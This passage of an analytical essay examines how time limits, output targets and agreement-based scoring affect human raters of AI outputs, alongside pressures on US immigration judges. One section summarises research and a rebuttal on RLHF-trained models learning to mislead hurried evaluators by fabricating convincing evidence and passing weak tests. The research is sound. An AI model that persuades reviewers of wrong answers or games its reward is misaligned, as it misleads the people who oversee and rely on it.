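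Under the memo's new targets, each court as a whole should complete 95% of new cases within a year, or within 60 days if the person is in detention, and finish 95% of full hearings on the first date scheduled. Owen defended such targets as ordinary and cited the law behind the six-month list as a precedent. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) called the one-year target mathematically impossible because pending cases had waited 636 days on average. But the target applies only to cases filed or reopened after the memo, so the age of the existing backlog doesn't prove that courts can't meet it.

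Owen wrote that EOIR was not bringing back individual measures "at the present time". The memo also made clear that a good evaluation wouldn't protect a judge's job, since the attorney general decides who stays. In 2026 a federal employment board ruled that the attorney general can dismiss immigration judges without cause, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported Justice Department fired 20 immigration judges*. Two dismissed judges planned to appeal.

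TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counted 279 judges who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 38% of those in post at the end of 2024. Under the previous administration, about 5% left each year. *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (Mathur and Bustillo, 2026) describes the experience of Amiena Khan, who supervised 36 judges in Manhattan. She spent a day of leave in December working mostly on performance evaluations, and that morning she received the email she had been dreading for months.

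EOIR's *Immigration Judge (IJ) Hiring* (2026) shows the number of permanent immigration judges falling from 735 in 2024 to 634 in 2025, then recovering to 753 in 2026 after 312 new appointments. EOIR (2026) announced in October that the courts had completed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal 2026. That is about 1,290 for each permanent judge in post at the end of the year, a third more than in 2024, although temporary judges did some of the work. Associated Press' *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) reported that the administration was packing courtrooms and giving people less notice of their hearings. Less notice can affect a decision even if the judge is as careful as before, because people have less time to find a lawyer or gather evidence.

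Asylum denials have also risen. TRAC found that judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. New appointments explain part of the rise, but judges who stayed also became stricter. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points.

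If these judges believe that granting asylum puts their jobs at risk, they have the same reason to be harsh as an elected judge before a vote. The timing only partly supports that explanation. The asylum grant rate had already fallen from more than 50% to 32% under the previous administration, before the mass dismissals and while there were no individual quotas. Immigration policy and the mix of cases also affect denial rates, as TRAC notes. A better test would compare the remaining judges' decisions in similar cases shortly before and after a colleague's dismissal, and check whether they changed more than decisions in courts where no judge was dismissed.

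## Do time limits and output targets make AI raters less careful?

An AI rater may get five minutes for a task and no pay for extra time. Many raters say this makes them rush. Experiments partly support this claim, but few have tested how different time limits affect people's judgments of AI outputs.

### Five minutes a task

Much of the testimony comes from people who rate Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. They grade and rewrite answers from systems such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. They numbered about 1,400, down from 1,800 that January, according to Fraizer's *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025). After a round of layoffs, managers told at least one team that its workload would increase. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI projects lost their jobs in August, and GlobalLogic was hit hardest, according to Goreja's *Over 200 Google AI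 raters laid off* (2025), which summarises a WIRED report.

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a woman who worked on Google projects through Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, said she checked facts all day with five minutes for each task. Another Digitive worker recalled the head of the rating projects telling raters to work faster or lose their jobs. A third said raters never knew whether they were at the top or in the middle, and some pushed themselves until they burned out.

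Some raters also lose money when they take longer. A worker at Telus, another vendor, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers say that on some Outlier projects, a rater who runs over can continue at a lower rate but gets nothing if the extra time runs out too. One of these workers, a teacher with a PhD, spent two hours reworking a document. The system flagged two problems, but the teacher could find only one before time ran out.

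Raters have made similar complaints in other years. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* summarised an earlier Bloomberg report about contractors at Appen and Accenture who checked answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, at "breakneck speeds". In *digital boss*, from November 2026, Salomons described training AI systems with software that gave his task to someone else if he went over the expected time.

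Raters can meet time targets by skipping slow tasks. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% had skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time, and 33% did so frequently every week. If raters skip the long or difficult outputs, the training data will contain too few of them, even if raters judge the rest carefully. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised content that they weren't qualified to judge. It then told them to rate the parts they understood, which made skipping these tasks harder to justify.

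All this evidence is workers' testimony, and it probably overrepresents unhappy workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found respondents through social media and workers' own networks, and AWU-CWA, as a union, had an interest in the answers. The workers also judged for themselves whether they had enough time. The vendors' logs could show how often raters exceeded their time limits and whether their accuracy suffered, but the companies haven't answered the complaint with such figures. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that Hitachi was responsible for its workers' conditions, and after the August layoffs it added that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

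Five minutes is enough for some tasks. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people compare 60 pairs of roughly 450-word stories on six qualities. They had no apparent reason to hurry, and the median time per pair was 5.2 minutes. But in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of about seven minutes (419 seconds) just to choose between two long answers to a hard question. A five-minute limit would cut that time by more than a quarter.

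Employers also demand accuracy. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected 97% accuracy from its content moderators, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity the same figure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, measuring accuracy should keep workers careful. But a timer covers every task, while a quality check may cover only a few. One Telus worker said the company rated its workers weekly on quality-control tasks. A rater who can recognise such tasks, or expects few of them, still gains by rushing through the others.

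### What happens when a target doubles

A made-up example shows how the cost of hurrying can grow. Suppose that one output in ten contains a flaw, and that a rater who spends t minutes on a flawed output spots the flaw with probability:

1 − e^(−t/10)

The rater notices a lot in the first few minutes and less in each minute after that. The table compares targets of 6 and 12 outputs an hour.

| | 6 outputs an hour | 12 outputs an hour |
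| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per output | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of spotting a flaw | 63% | 39% |
| Flawed outputs seen per hour | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Flaws caught per hour | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Flaws missed per hour | 0.22 | 0.73 |

Under the higher target, the rater's output doubles and missed flaws more than triple. The rater also catches more flaws per hour, so an employer who counted only the catches would think the higher target had worked.

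The result depends on how well the flaws are hidden. If every flaw were obvious, hurrying would not make the rater miss any more of them. If 80% are obvious at a glance and only the rest follow the formula, the rater misses about 0.04 flaws an hour at the lower target and 0.15 at the higher one. Misses still more than triple, but the rater now misses one extra flaw every ten hours at the higher target, instead of one every two.

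The employer could also spend the time it saves on a second opinion. Under this formula, two raters who each spend five minutes on an output will both miss a flaw 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61), as often as one rater who spends ten minutes. But this is true only if their mistakes are independent, and two raters who both trust a confident tone will tend to miss the same flaws.

### What people do with less time

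In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people worked on a pathology task with advice from an AI system, sometimes under time pressure. The researchers measured reliance on the AI by how far each person moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. Average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

Relying on the AI isn't always a mistake, since a hurried person who copies good advice may do better than one who ignores it. The participants also worked more like reviewers than like raters comparing two chatbot answers. Still, *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies as establishing that a shorter time limit increases reliance on tools. Its researchers gave 40 people either one hour or four to build web applications with AI tools, and used the two limits to check whether their new measure of reliance worked.

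Scoring can make people hurry even when they have no time limit. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, told some online workers that an AI system would evaluate their work and others that a person would. Those told to expect an AI evaluator produced more, but for a given amount of output, their work was of lower quality, whether people or an AI model graded it. They also used outside tools more, including AI models, although that didn't seem to explain the drop in quality. Scale AI uses AI agents to check its annotators, so something similar could happen there, but Almog and colleagues didn't study raters under an output target.

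Two studies of people judging AI-made content found that slower answers were more accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), the median judgment took 34 seconds. Slower judgments about whether content was true were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. Slower judgments about whether an AI had made the content were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for faster ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) asked 165 people to tell real pictures from artificial ones. Quick decisions were close to random, and accuracy rose steadily with viewing time.

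In both studies, people chose how long to look. The slower ones may have been more careful or more interested, and might have done better even under a time limit. *Interrupting the Chain* calls its comparison exploratory because each person gave several answers and the analysis didn't adjust for that.

More time can also make people too suspicious. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who thought for longer rejected more of an AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who spent longer checking an AI's annotations changed more entries that were already right. If deadlines make people accept more of the AI's answers and extra time makes them reject more, a time limit may change the kind of mistakes they make while barely affecting total accuracy. A tight limit would then be a bigger problem for an employer concerned mainly about missed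 errors than for one concerned mainly about false alarms.

Fast raters aren't necessarily careless either. In the story comparisons described above, the fastest rater took a median of 108 seconds per pair. Reading both stories in that time requires about 500 words a minute, roughly twice the usual speed, even without allowing time to give ratings. The researchers kept this rater's answers because the pace was steady and leaving them out changed the overall result no more than leaving out some much slower raters did. The small effect on the overall result doesn't show that the fast rater judged each pair well.

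Better tools can save time without making raters less careful, but an employer that only shortens the timer doesn't get this benefit. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), experienced annotators of machine translations disagreed less with one another and with their own earlier answers when given clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a colour-coded scale. Showing them several translations side by side then cut the time per item, and three at a time gave the best balance of speed and consistency. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work, found that comparing two outputs identified the better one more reliably and in less time than scoring them against an expert's rubric. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, speed and care may compete less in a well-designed task.

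### Judging by length and tone

Raters who can't check every claim have to rely on cues that are quicker to see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer a fluent answer even when it is wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that an assertive tone makes people overlook factual errors, a result that Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive the answers sounded, not how much time people had. People probably depend more on such cues when they hurry, but these findings don't establish that.

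Length is sometimes a fair guide to quality, since a good legal answer may be longer because it covers exceptions that a poor one leaves out. To separate the two, *JudgmentBench* regenerated the worse output in some pairs to reverse which output was longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 of these pairs. Researchers could use the same method to test for haste. If raters under a tight limit choose the longer answer more often, even when it is worse, they are using length as a shortcut.

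A uniform time limit affects long outputs most. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that the same rater generally took longer over longer texts (a correlation of 0.47), though raters may have skimmed some of them. *ResponseRank* also trains reward models to treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. This works when a rater decides quickly because one answer is plainly better, but if the rater is rushing to meet a time limit, the reward model could mistake a guess for a strong preference. *ResponseRank* suggests that unusually fast raters may have caused this sort of problem in its data.

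Shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer, do more harm than random guesses because their errors consistently favor the same kind of answer. Suppose that careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, and that the worse answer is longer. If time pressure makes them guess at random on 40% of the choices, they still choose the better answer 68% of the time, and a reward model learns the right order with less confidence. If they choose the longer answer in those cases instead, they choose the better one only 48% of the time. The reward model then learns to prefer the worse answer, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't help.

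Errors in real ratings don't always cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute such errors to people who have no real opinion or who form one on the spot. Time pressure may make both more likely, but they didn't examine time limits.

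Stress could also change what raters prefer, not just how closely they look. Raters who spend weeks on distressing content under the same pressure might all come to favor the same kinds of answer, and a reward model would learn that preference. For now this is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by deciding how large a difference would count, then auditing publicly available models for traces in their wording, conversational style and handling of safety topics. But such traces could have many other causes. Comparing the same raters' choices early and late in a stressful project would be a stronger test, though only the companies have most of those records.

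### Models that learn to persuade people in a hurry

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF by having people judge their outputs. In one task, 35 people recruited online saw a question about a passage, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

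| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with a reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but hardly more accurate. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on programs after it (558 seconds, up from 540), so they weren't slacking.

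Wen and colleagues never varied the time, so their results can't show how many of these mistakes came from the limit. For the questions, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words), too long for anyone to read properly in three minutes. People had to rely partly on the model's argument, and the trained models argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. To check programs, people wrote a few simple tests. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. This is less surprising given that the researchers had rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

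In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll challenged the training half of the experiment. They found that the reward models for the questions were not given the passage, so these models could reward arguments only for sounding right. The software also cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model in the general reward model setting, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

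People given three minutes did approve most of the wrong answers that the trained models argued for. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training produces such models, and the size of the effect is probably inflated.

### Working time and waiting time

In US courts, the six-month list sped up decisions and probably made some rulings slightly worse. The effect on raters could well be larger. A motion spends most of its months waiting in a queue, so a judge can decide it three weeks sooner by starting earlier, without spending fewer hours on it. But a rater's five minutes are all working time, so cutting them to three means reading less, reading faster or skipping a check, unless the rater was wasting time before.

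Deadlines seem to produce a last-minute rush in both kinds of work. In *HoT* (2025), people had 20 minutes to check ten pieces of AI reasoning. Most of the answers looked genuine, but some participants picked answers at random near the end to finish quickly. The researchers threw out answers given in under five seconds. They also recorded "incorrect" whenever someone spent more than two minutes on a question, assuming the person wasn't confident in the answer, so the time limit can produce rejections that no participant chose.

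The studies of courts could use appeals as a rough check on quality, but nobody appeals a rating. Researchers would instead need to assign time limits at random and use outputs with known flaws, some obvious and some subtle. None of the experiments described here did this with paid raters comparing chatbot answers, and none trained reward models on hurried and unhurried ratings to see whether the resulting chatbots differed. Output targets need a separate test because a rater with an hourly target, unlike one with a strict time limit, can take ten minutes on a hard output and make up the time on easy ones.

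## Does scoring raters by agreement make them conform?

When an employer scores raters by how often they match other people, a rater can lose points for an honest answer. In theory, this rewards raters for reporting what they expect others to say. The experimental results are more mixed. In some experiments, online workers who earned money for matching became more accurate, but none of them were rating a language model's outputs, and most of the tasks had a right answer that the majority could find.

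### How matches turn into pay and work

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studied how AI agents persuade and deceive one another. In the study, 247 people answered questions about transcripts of the agents at work, and their yes-or-no answers matched an automatic scorer's 75% of the time. Many of those matches would have happened by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.45. The researchers were checking the scorer, and nobody's pay depended on matching it.

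Some researchers use a weaker correction for chance. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected if they had picked labels at random, and the researchers took this as a sign of high consistency. The comparison rules out random clicking but not a shared habit of favoring one label. If three people didn't read the items and each picked the same favorite label 70% of the time and each of the other labels 10% of the time, all three would agree on 35% of items.

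*Learning to Incentivize* (2016) defines one bonus for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen colleague and another for matching the majority of the other workers. If the others are tied, either answer earns the second bonus.

Matching can also decide who gets work. For *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of AI judges, the researchers wrote ten test comparisons and accepted only people who got at least nine right. Applicants also needed a 99% approval rate on Prolific, the recruitment platform. Once raters are hired, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% on measures such as harshness, so that someone can help them improve. Employers might drop them instead. Coyne notes that developers have to choose whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected answers, and finds that they handle such choices very differently, often without fully explaining why.

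### When honesty costs points

Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers about a historical event. Answer A is long and polished, and B is short and plain. The rater looks up a date in A, finds it is wrong and becomes 90% sure that B is better. But few colleagues will check the date, so the rater expects 70% of them to choose A. If the employer awards one point for matching a randomly chosen colleague, reporting B earns 0.3 points on average and reporting A earns 0.7. A rater who wants the points should report A, however sure they are that B is better, because the score depends only on agreement.

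Raters scored by agreement try to guess one another's views, whereas a worker in the yes-man theory guesses one manager's view. The raters' most popular answer may therefore be one that nobody believes. If every rater prefers B but expects the others to choose A, they will all report A and get full marks. The results will then seem to confirm their expectations.

Gold questions can change the calculation. Let g be the share of items that are gold questions with correct answers, each worth the same one point, and suppose the rater can't tell them from the rest. The average scores are:

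Report B: 0.9g + 0.3(1 − g)

Report A: 0.1g + 0.7(1 − g)

Reporting B earns more only if g is above one third. At exactly one third, both reports earn 0.5 points. The employer would therefore have to spend more than a third of its raters' time on questions it has already answered.

Scoring raters against a majority raises the threshold further, because a majority is easier to predict than one person. The table assumes each colleague independently has a 70% chance of choosing A.

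| Whom the rater has to match | Chance that A matches | Share of gold questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random colleague | 70% | 33% |
| The majority of three colleagues | 78% | 42% |
| The majority of five colleagues | 84% | 46% |
| The majority of a very large group | almost 100% | 56% |

The first of several assumptions behind these thresholds is that any item is equally likely to be a gold question. In practice, employers need gold questions with settled answers, so a rater can guess that a close call probably isn't gold. If the rater puts the chance that an item is gold at 5%, reporting A earns about twice as much as reporting B, even if half the batch is gold.

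The calculation also gives every match the same value. If a gold question counts four times as much as an ordinary item, the one-third threshold falls to one ninth. Finally, the calculation assumes that the rater cares only about points. Without any gold questions, this rater loses 0.4 points per item by answering honestly, and some people would accept that loss to give their real opinion.

On many items, scoring raters by agreement doesn't conflict with honesty. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, showed that a simple bonus for matching a colleague's answer rewards honesty whenever workers think their own answer is the one the colleague is most likely to give. The bonus fails when a worker has noticed something that others will probably miss, which is when a second opinion is most useful to an employer.

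### When the gold answer is wrong

The people who write gold answers make mistakes too. If they are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the rater's, the threshold for matching one colleague rises from 33% to 38%, and if they are right 80% of the time, it rises to 45%. If they do no better than chance, no number of gold questions gives raters a better score for answering honestly.

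The problem is worse if the person who wrote the gold answer made the same mistake as the majority. Suppose answer A contains a wrong date, but that person and most raters missed it and chose A. The gold question then rewards the error, and adding more questions like it strengthens the reward. A rater who noticed the wrong date and rejected A fails both the accuracy check and the agreement check, and so looks careless.

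### Mistakes that more raters don't fix

Collecting more ratings helps only if raters make their mistakes independently. When raters share a guess about what the majority will choose, or a shortcut such as choosing the longer answer, their mistakes don't cancel out.

Suppose honest raters choose the better answer, B, 60% of the time. In one version of the project, raters get bored and pick at random on a quarter of the choices. In another, for a quarter of the choices, they report what they expect the majority to say, and they all expect A.

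| | Honest raters | A quarter picked at random | A quarter guess the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices for B | 60% | 57.5% | 45% |
| Chance that most of 25 raters choose B | 85% | 78% | 31% |
| Chance that most of 101 raters choose B | 98% | 94% | 16% |
| B's lead in the reward model, in points | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

Random picking wastes money, but the developer can make up for it by hiring more raters. When raters tend to make the same wrong guess, hiring more of them makes it more certain that the majority will be wrong. The last row comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. The negative lead means the reward model scores A higher, although most raters don't prefer A.

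Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same statistical point about stress, and add that averaging doesn't remove a bias the raters share, even if they never influence one another. If their errors are also correlated, each extra rater adds less information than the last. By a standard formula, n raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

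The effect of stress is still a hypothesis, but the statistics apply to any shared pressure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that ordinary agreement checks won't remove this kind of bias.

### Questions with more than one good answer

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied questions for which a single rater may consider several answers reasonable. For example, a comment might be toxic if the speaker meant it as an insult, but harmless if the speaker was joking with a friend. Most rating tasks still make the rater pick one answer, so the record doesn't show that the rater would have accepted the other.

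An agreement score can be meaningless when raters find more than one label defensible. Two raters who both think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible have the same opinion, but if each picks a label at random, they will match only half the time, and the other half will count as disagreement. Rewarding them for matching gives both a reason to pick the more common label. Neither is lying, since both consider that label reasonable, but if it is "not toxic", the data will show a consensus on it even though both raters found either label defensible.

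Guerdan and colleagues studied how developers choose an AI model to replace human raters, not how raters are paid. Developers usually pick the model that agrees with people most. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, the study compared choices based on single answers with choices based on all the answers a rater found reasonable. On the toxicity task, the best model ranked seventh of eight when people had to give a single answer, and the model that ranked first was 30% less consistent with people's decisions. They proved that single answers can't reveal what raters found reasonable unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit, such as choosing "maybe".

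Disagreement also depends on how the employer asks the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged pairs of chatbot replies from an Anthropic dataset. At different times, they graded each reply from one to five and chose between the two. Agreement between any two students was about the same in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the grades and 0.43 for the choices. But the students disagreed on mostly different items in each format, and very few items were ambiguous in both.

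The students weren't very consistent with themselves either. Dsouza and Kovatchev used each student's grades to work out which reply the student should prefer, and this matched the student's direct choice 60% of the time. Two students choosing directly agreed 59% of the time. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a commercial project with a detailed rubric might get more consistent answers. Still, an employer that punished these students for disagreeing with a colleague would often have been punishing them for something they did about as often with their own earlier answers.

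Dropping the most disputed 13% of the choices raised kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.43 to 0.72. Dsouza and Kovatchev consider the remaining data high quality. But the increase is partly automatic, because removing the items people disagree on always raises agreement.

Low kappas are normal for subjective questions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech. An employer that expects raters to agree as much on these questions as on spelling errors will get that agreement only if raters learn to choose the label they think others will choose.

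### Removing raters without changing anyone's mind

An employer can change the majority answer by changing who votes. Suppose five raters call a prompt harmless and four call it harmful. If the employer removes three of the five for unreliable work, the majority becomes "harmful", though nobody has changed an answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues found an effect like this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They checked whether each person gave similar scores to pairs of prompts with very similar meanings. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore left a stricter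 group, which explains why 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped.

This effect comes from screening, so it isn't evidence about incentives. The raters had finished their work before anyone filtered them, so the filter couldn't have influenced their answers. The filter also measured whether raters agreed with themselves, while an agreement score measures whether they agree with others. A rater with an unusual but steady view would pass the filter but get a low agreement score.

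The stricter verdicts weren't necessarily better. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that traits such as age or politics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so an employer couldn't easily screen them out before hiring.

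Screening raters by agreement can give them an incentive to conform once they know about it. A rater who has seen colleagues removed from a project for giving unusual answers has a reason to stop giving such answers. An employer could separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of removing raters by comparing each rater's answers before and after they learn of the rule.

### What agreement scores catch

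Agreement scores are popular partly because they catch careless raters, and on clear questions they do so quickly. Suppose 95% of honest raters give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. An honest rater will match a random colleague 90.5% of the time and someone clicking at random will match 50%, so a handful of questions is enough to raise suspicion.

On disputed questions, an agreement score is bad at separating honest raters from people who click at random. If honest raters split 70 to 30 between two answers, an honest rater will match a randomly chosen colleague 58% of the time, and a random clicker will match one 50% of the time. An employer would need about 150 comparisons to tell them apart with any confidence. The score is therefore most useful on questions where raters mostly agree, which is also where they have the least reason to hide an honest opinion.

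Raters can also agree closely because they judge the work the same way. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found no large rater effects among trained essay markers, meaning that few were consistently harsh, lenient or fond of middle grades. A few poor markers add noise, but they don't shift the scores in one direction. The trained markers may have learned the rubric well, which is what their employer wants for an exam, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on who marks the essay.

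Raters of AI outputs could learn a rubric too. The comparison is weaker when a developer wants to know what people prefer, because a rubric replaces the opinions the developer wants to collect. Kappa can also make good raters look worse than they are. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed grades of news summaries and found that 77% of pairs of grades for factual accuracy were within one point of each other, but the weighted kappa was only 0.50. They attribute the low kappa to raters giving most summaries high marks.

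### Experiments with pay for matching

Faltings and colleagues tested whether a reward for matching makes people follow a misleading hint. They asked online workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The true total was 34, but some workers first read that such images contained 60 devices on average. The table gives the gap between the workers' average count and the true total.

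| Pay | No hint | Told to expect 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for coming within one of another worker's count | 0.35 | 3.34 |

The false hint skewed people's answers under every kind of pay. The matching bonus seemed to reduce this effect compared with a flat 5 cents, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and workers who earned a flat 1 cent did slightly better than those offered the bonus. So the experiment gives little evidence that the bonus made people more accurate or more likely to follow the hint. The researchers also ran each kind of pay at a different time instead of assigning workers at random. A bonus that paid more for matching on an unexpected count reduced the gap to 0.80.

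In *What Will Others Choose?*, Rao, Huang and Fu asked workers to look at a photograph taken inside a building and mark on a floor plan where the camera had been. They told each worker, at random, that pay depended on being close to either the true spot or the majority's answer. After removing careless entries, they had 84 workers and five photographs. Across the photographs as a whole, workers offered the majority reward were more accurate, and their answers clustered more tightly.

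That is strong evidence against the simple theory, at least for this kind of task. Workers couldn't see each other's answers, so their best clue to where others would put the pin was a staircase or a corner in the photograph. To predict what others would notice, they had to look harder at the photograph itself. The largest cluster of answers also tended to be the correct one. Sun, Dance and colleagues warn in *How to Assure the Quality of Human Computation Tasks* that agreement works well on easy tasks but poorly on moderately difficult ones, because most of the answers may be wrong.

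Another experiment had a similar result to Rao's. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested many incentives on online workers classifying a website's content. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), a penalty for disagreeing with others was one of the two most successful incentives, while purely social incentives had no measurable effect.

Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, used a more subjective task. They asked 1,135 workers to label the main emotion in tweets, offered a 10-cent bonus on a 50-cent payment, and worded the reason for the bonus in six ways. The wording made no difference on easy tweets. On sarcastic or confusing ones, workers agreed with one another most when the bonus was for answers that matched others and were "at the same time novel", and least when it was for extra effort.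 Offering the bonus just for agreeing with other workers didn't produce significantly more agreement than offering it for effort.

Emotion labels are probably closer to chatbot preferences than floor plans are, but this study can't separate accuracy from conformity. It counted a label as correct if it was the most popular one for that tweet or had at least half as many votes as the most popular one. A worker who gave up an honest minority reading to match the most popular label would therefore have been scored as more accurate.

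The ESP game provides the clearest sign of people exploiting a reward for matching. Two players see the same image and score when they type the same label. Faltings and colleagues note that players could do well by typing very common words, and that a list of "taboo" words that earned nothing was added in response. They also cite an experiment in which online workers learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information, though the experiment was a repeated game that took little effort.

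None of the experiments described here varied whether people rating a language model's outputs were paid for agreement. A direct test would randomly assign raters to receive either a bonus for agreeing with other raters or a fixed wage, then give both groups answer pairs like the one with the wrong date, where a careful reader can see that the popular answer is worse.

### Pressure to agree at work

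Evidence from workplaces is thinner, and little of it involves a score. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reprinted a Guardian report by Varsha Bansal on people who rate Google's AI products through GlobalLogic. One rater said that after she submitted her ratings, others judged the same cases, and if their answers differed, the raters met to reach a consensus. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". She also said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently, so two careful people might disagree because they remembered different versions.

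Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that such meetings can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. A rater may agree strategically by giving in, or conform by coming to share the other's view. The developer can't tell from the final ratings which happened. Either way, it has two matching answers that reflect one person's judgment. Chinese judges created the same false appearance of a second opinion when they asked the appeal court for instructions before ruling.

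This is one worker's account, and she didn't say that disagreement affected her pay. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. If so, any distortion would affect Google's measurements of its products' quality before it affected the products.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two companies where people labelled images for computer vision systems, along with interviews with annotators, managers and the engineers who used the data. The researchers found that annotators had little room for their own views, because clients and managers had already decided which categories existed and what they meant. Annotators in that position learn to see an image as the client would.

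Learning the client's view is a problem only if the client wanted the annotators' own opinions. If a company has decided what counts as a pedestrian, an annotator who applies that definition is doing the job properly. But giving the client's view does harm when a developer asks raters which of two answers they prefer and treats their replies as independent opinions.

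## When does it become safer for a reviewer to accept the AI's output?

A rater scored by agreement has to guess what colleagues will say, but a reviewer can usually see the AI's answer. If the employer checks every override but only a few accepted outputs, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame has a reason to accept outputs they believe are bad. The strength of that reason depends on how often the employer finds wrong overrides and wrong acceptances.

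### The override threshold

Suppose an AI tool drafts replies to a bank's customers, and a reviewer either accepts each draft or rejects it and writes a new one. The reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a particular draft is bad. The bank detects a wrongful approval with probability a and a wrongful rejection with probability r, and either one costs the reviewer one point. The average losses are:

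Accept: p × a

Reject: (1 − p) × r

Rejecting is safer when accepting would cost more on average, which happens when:

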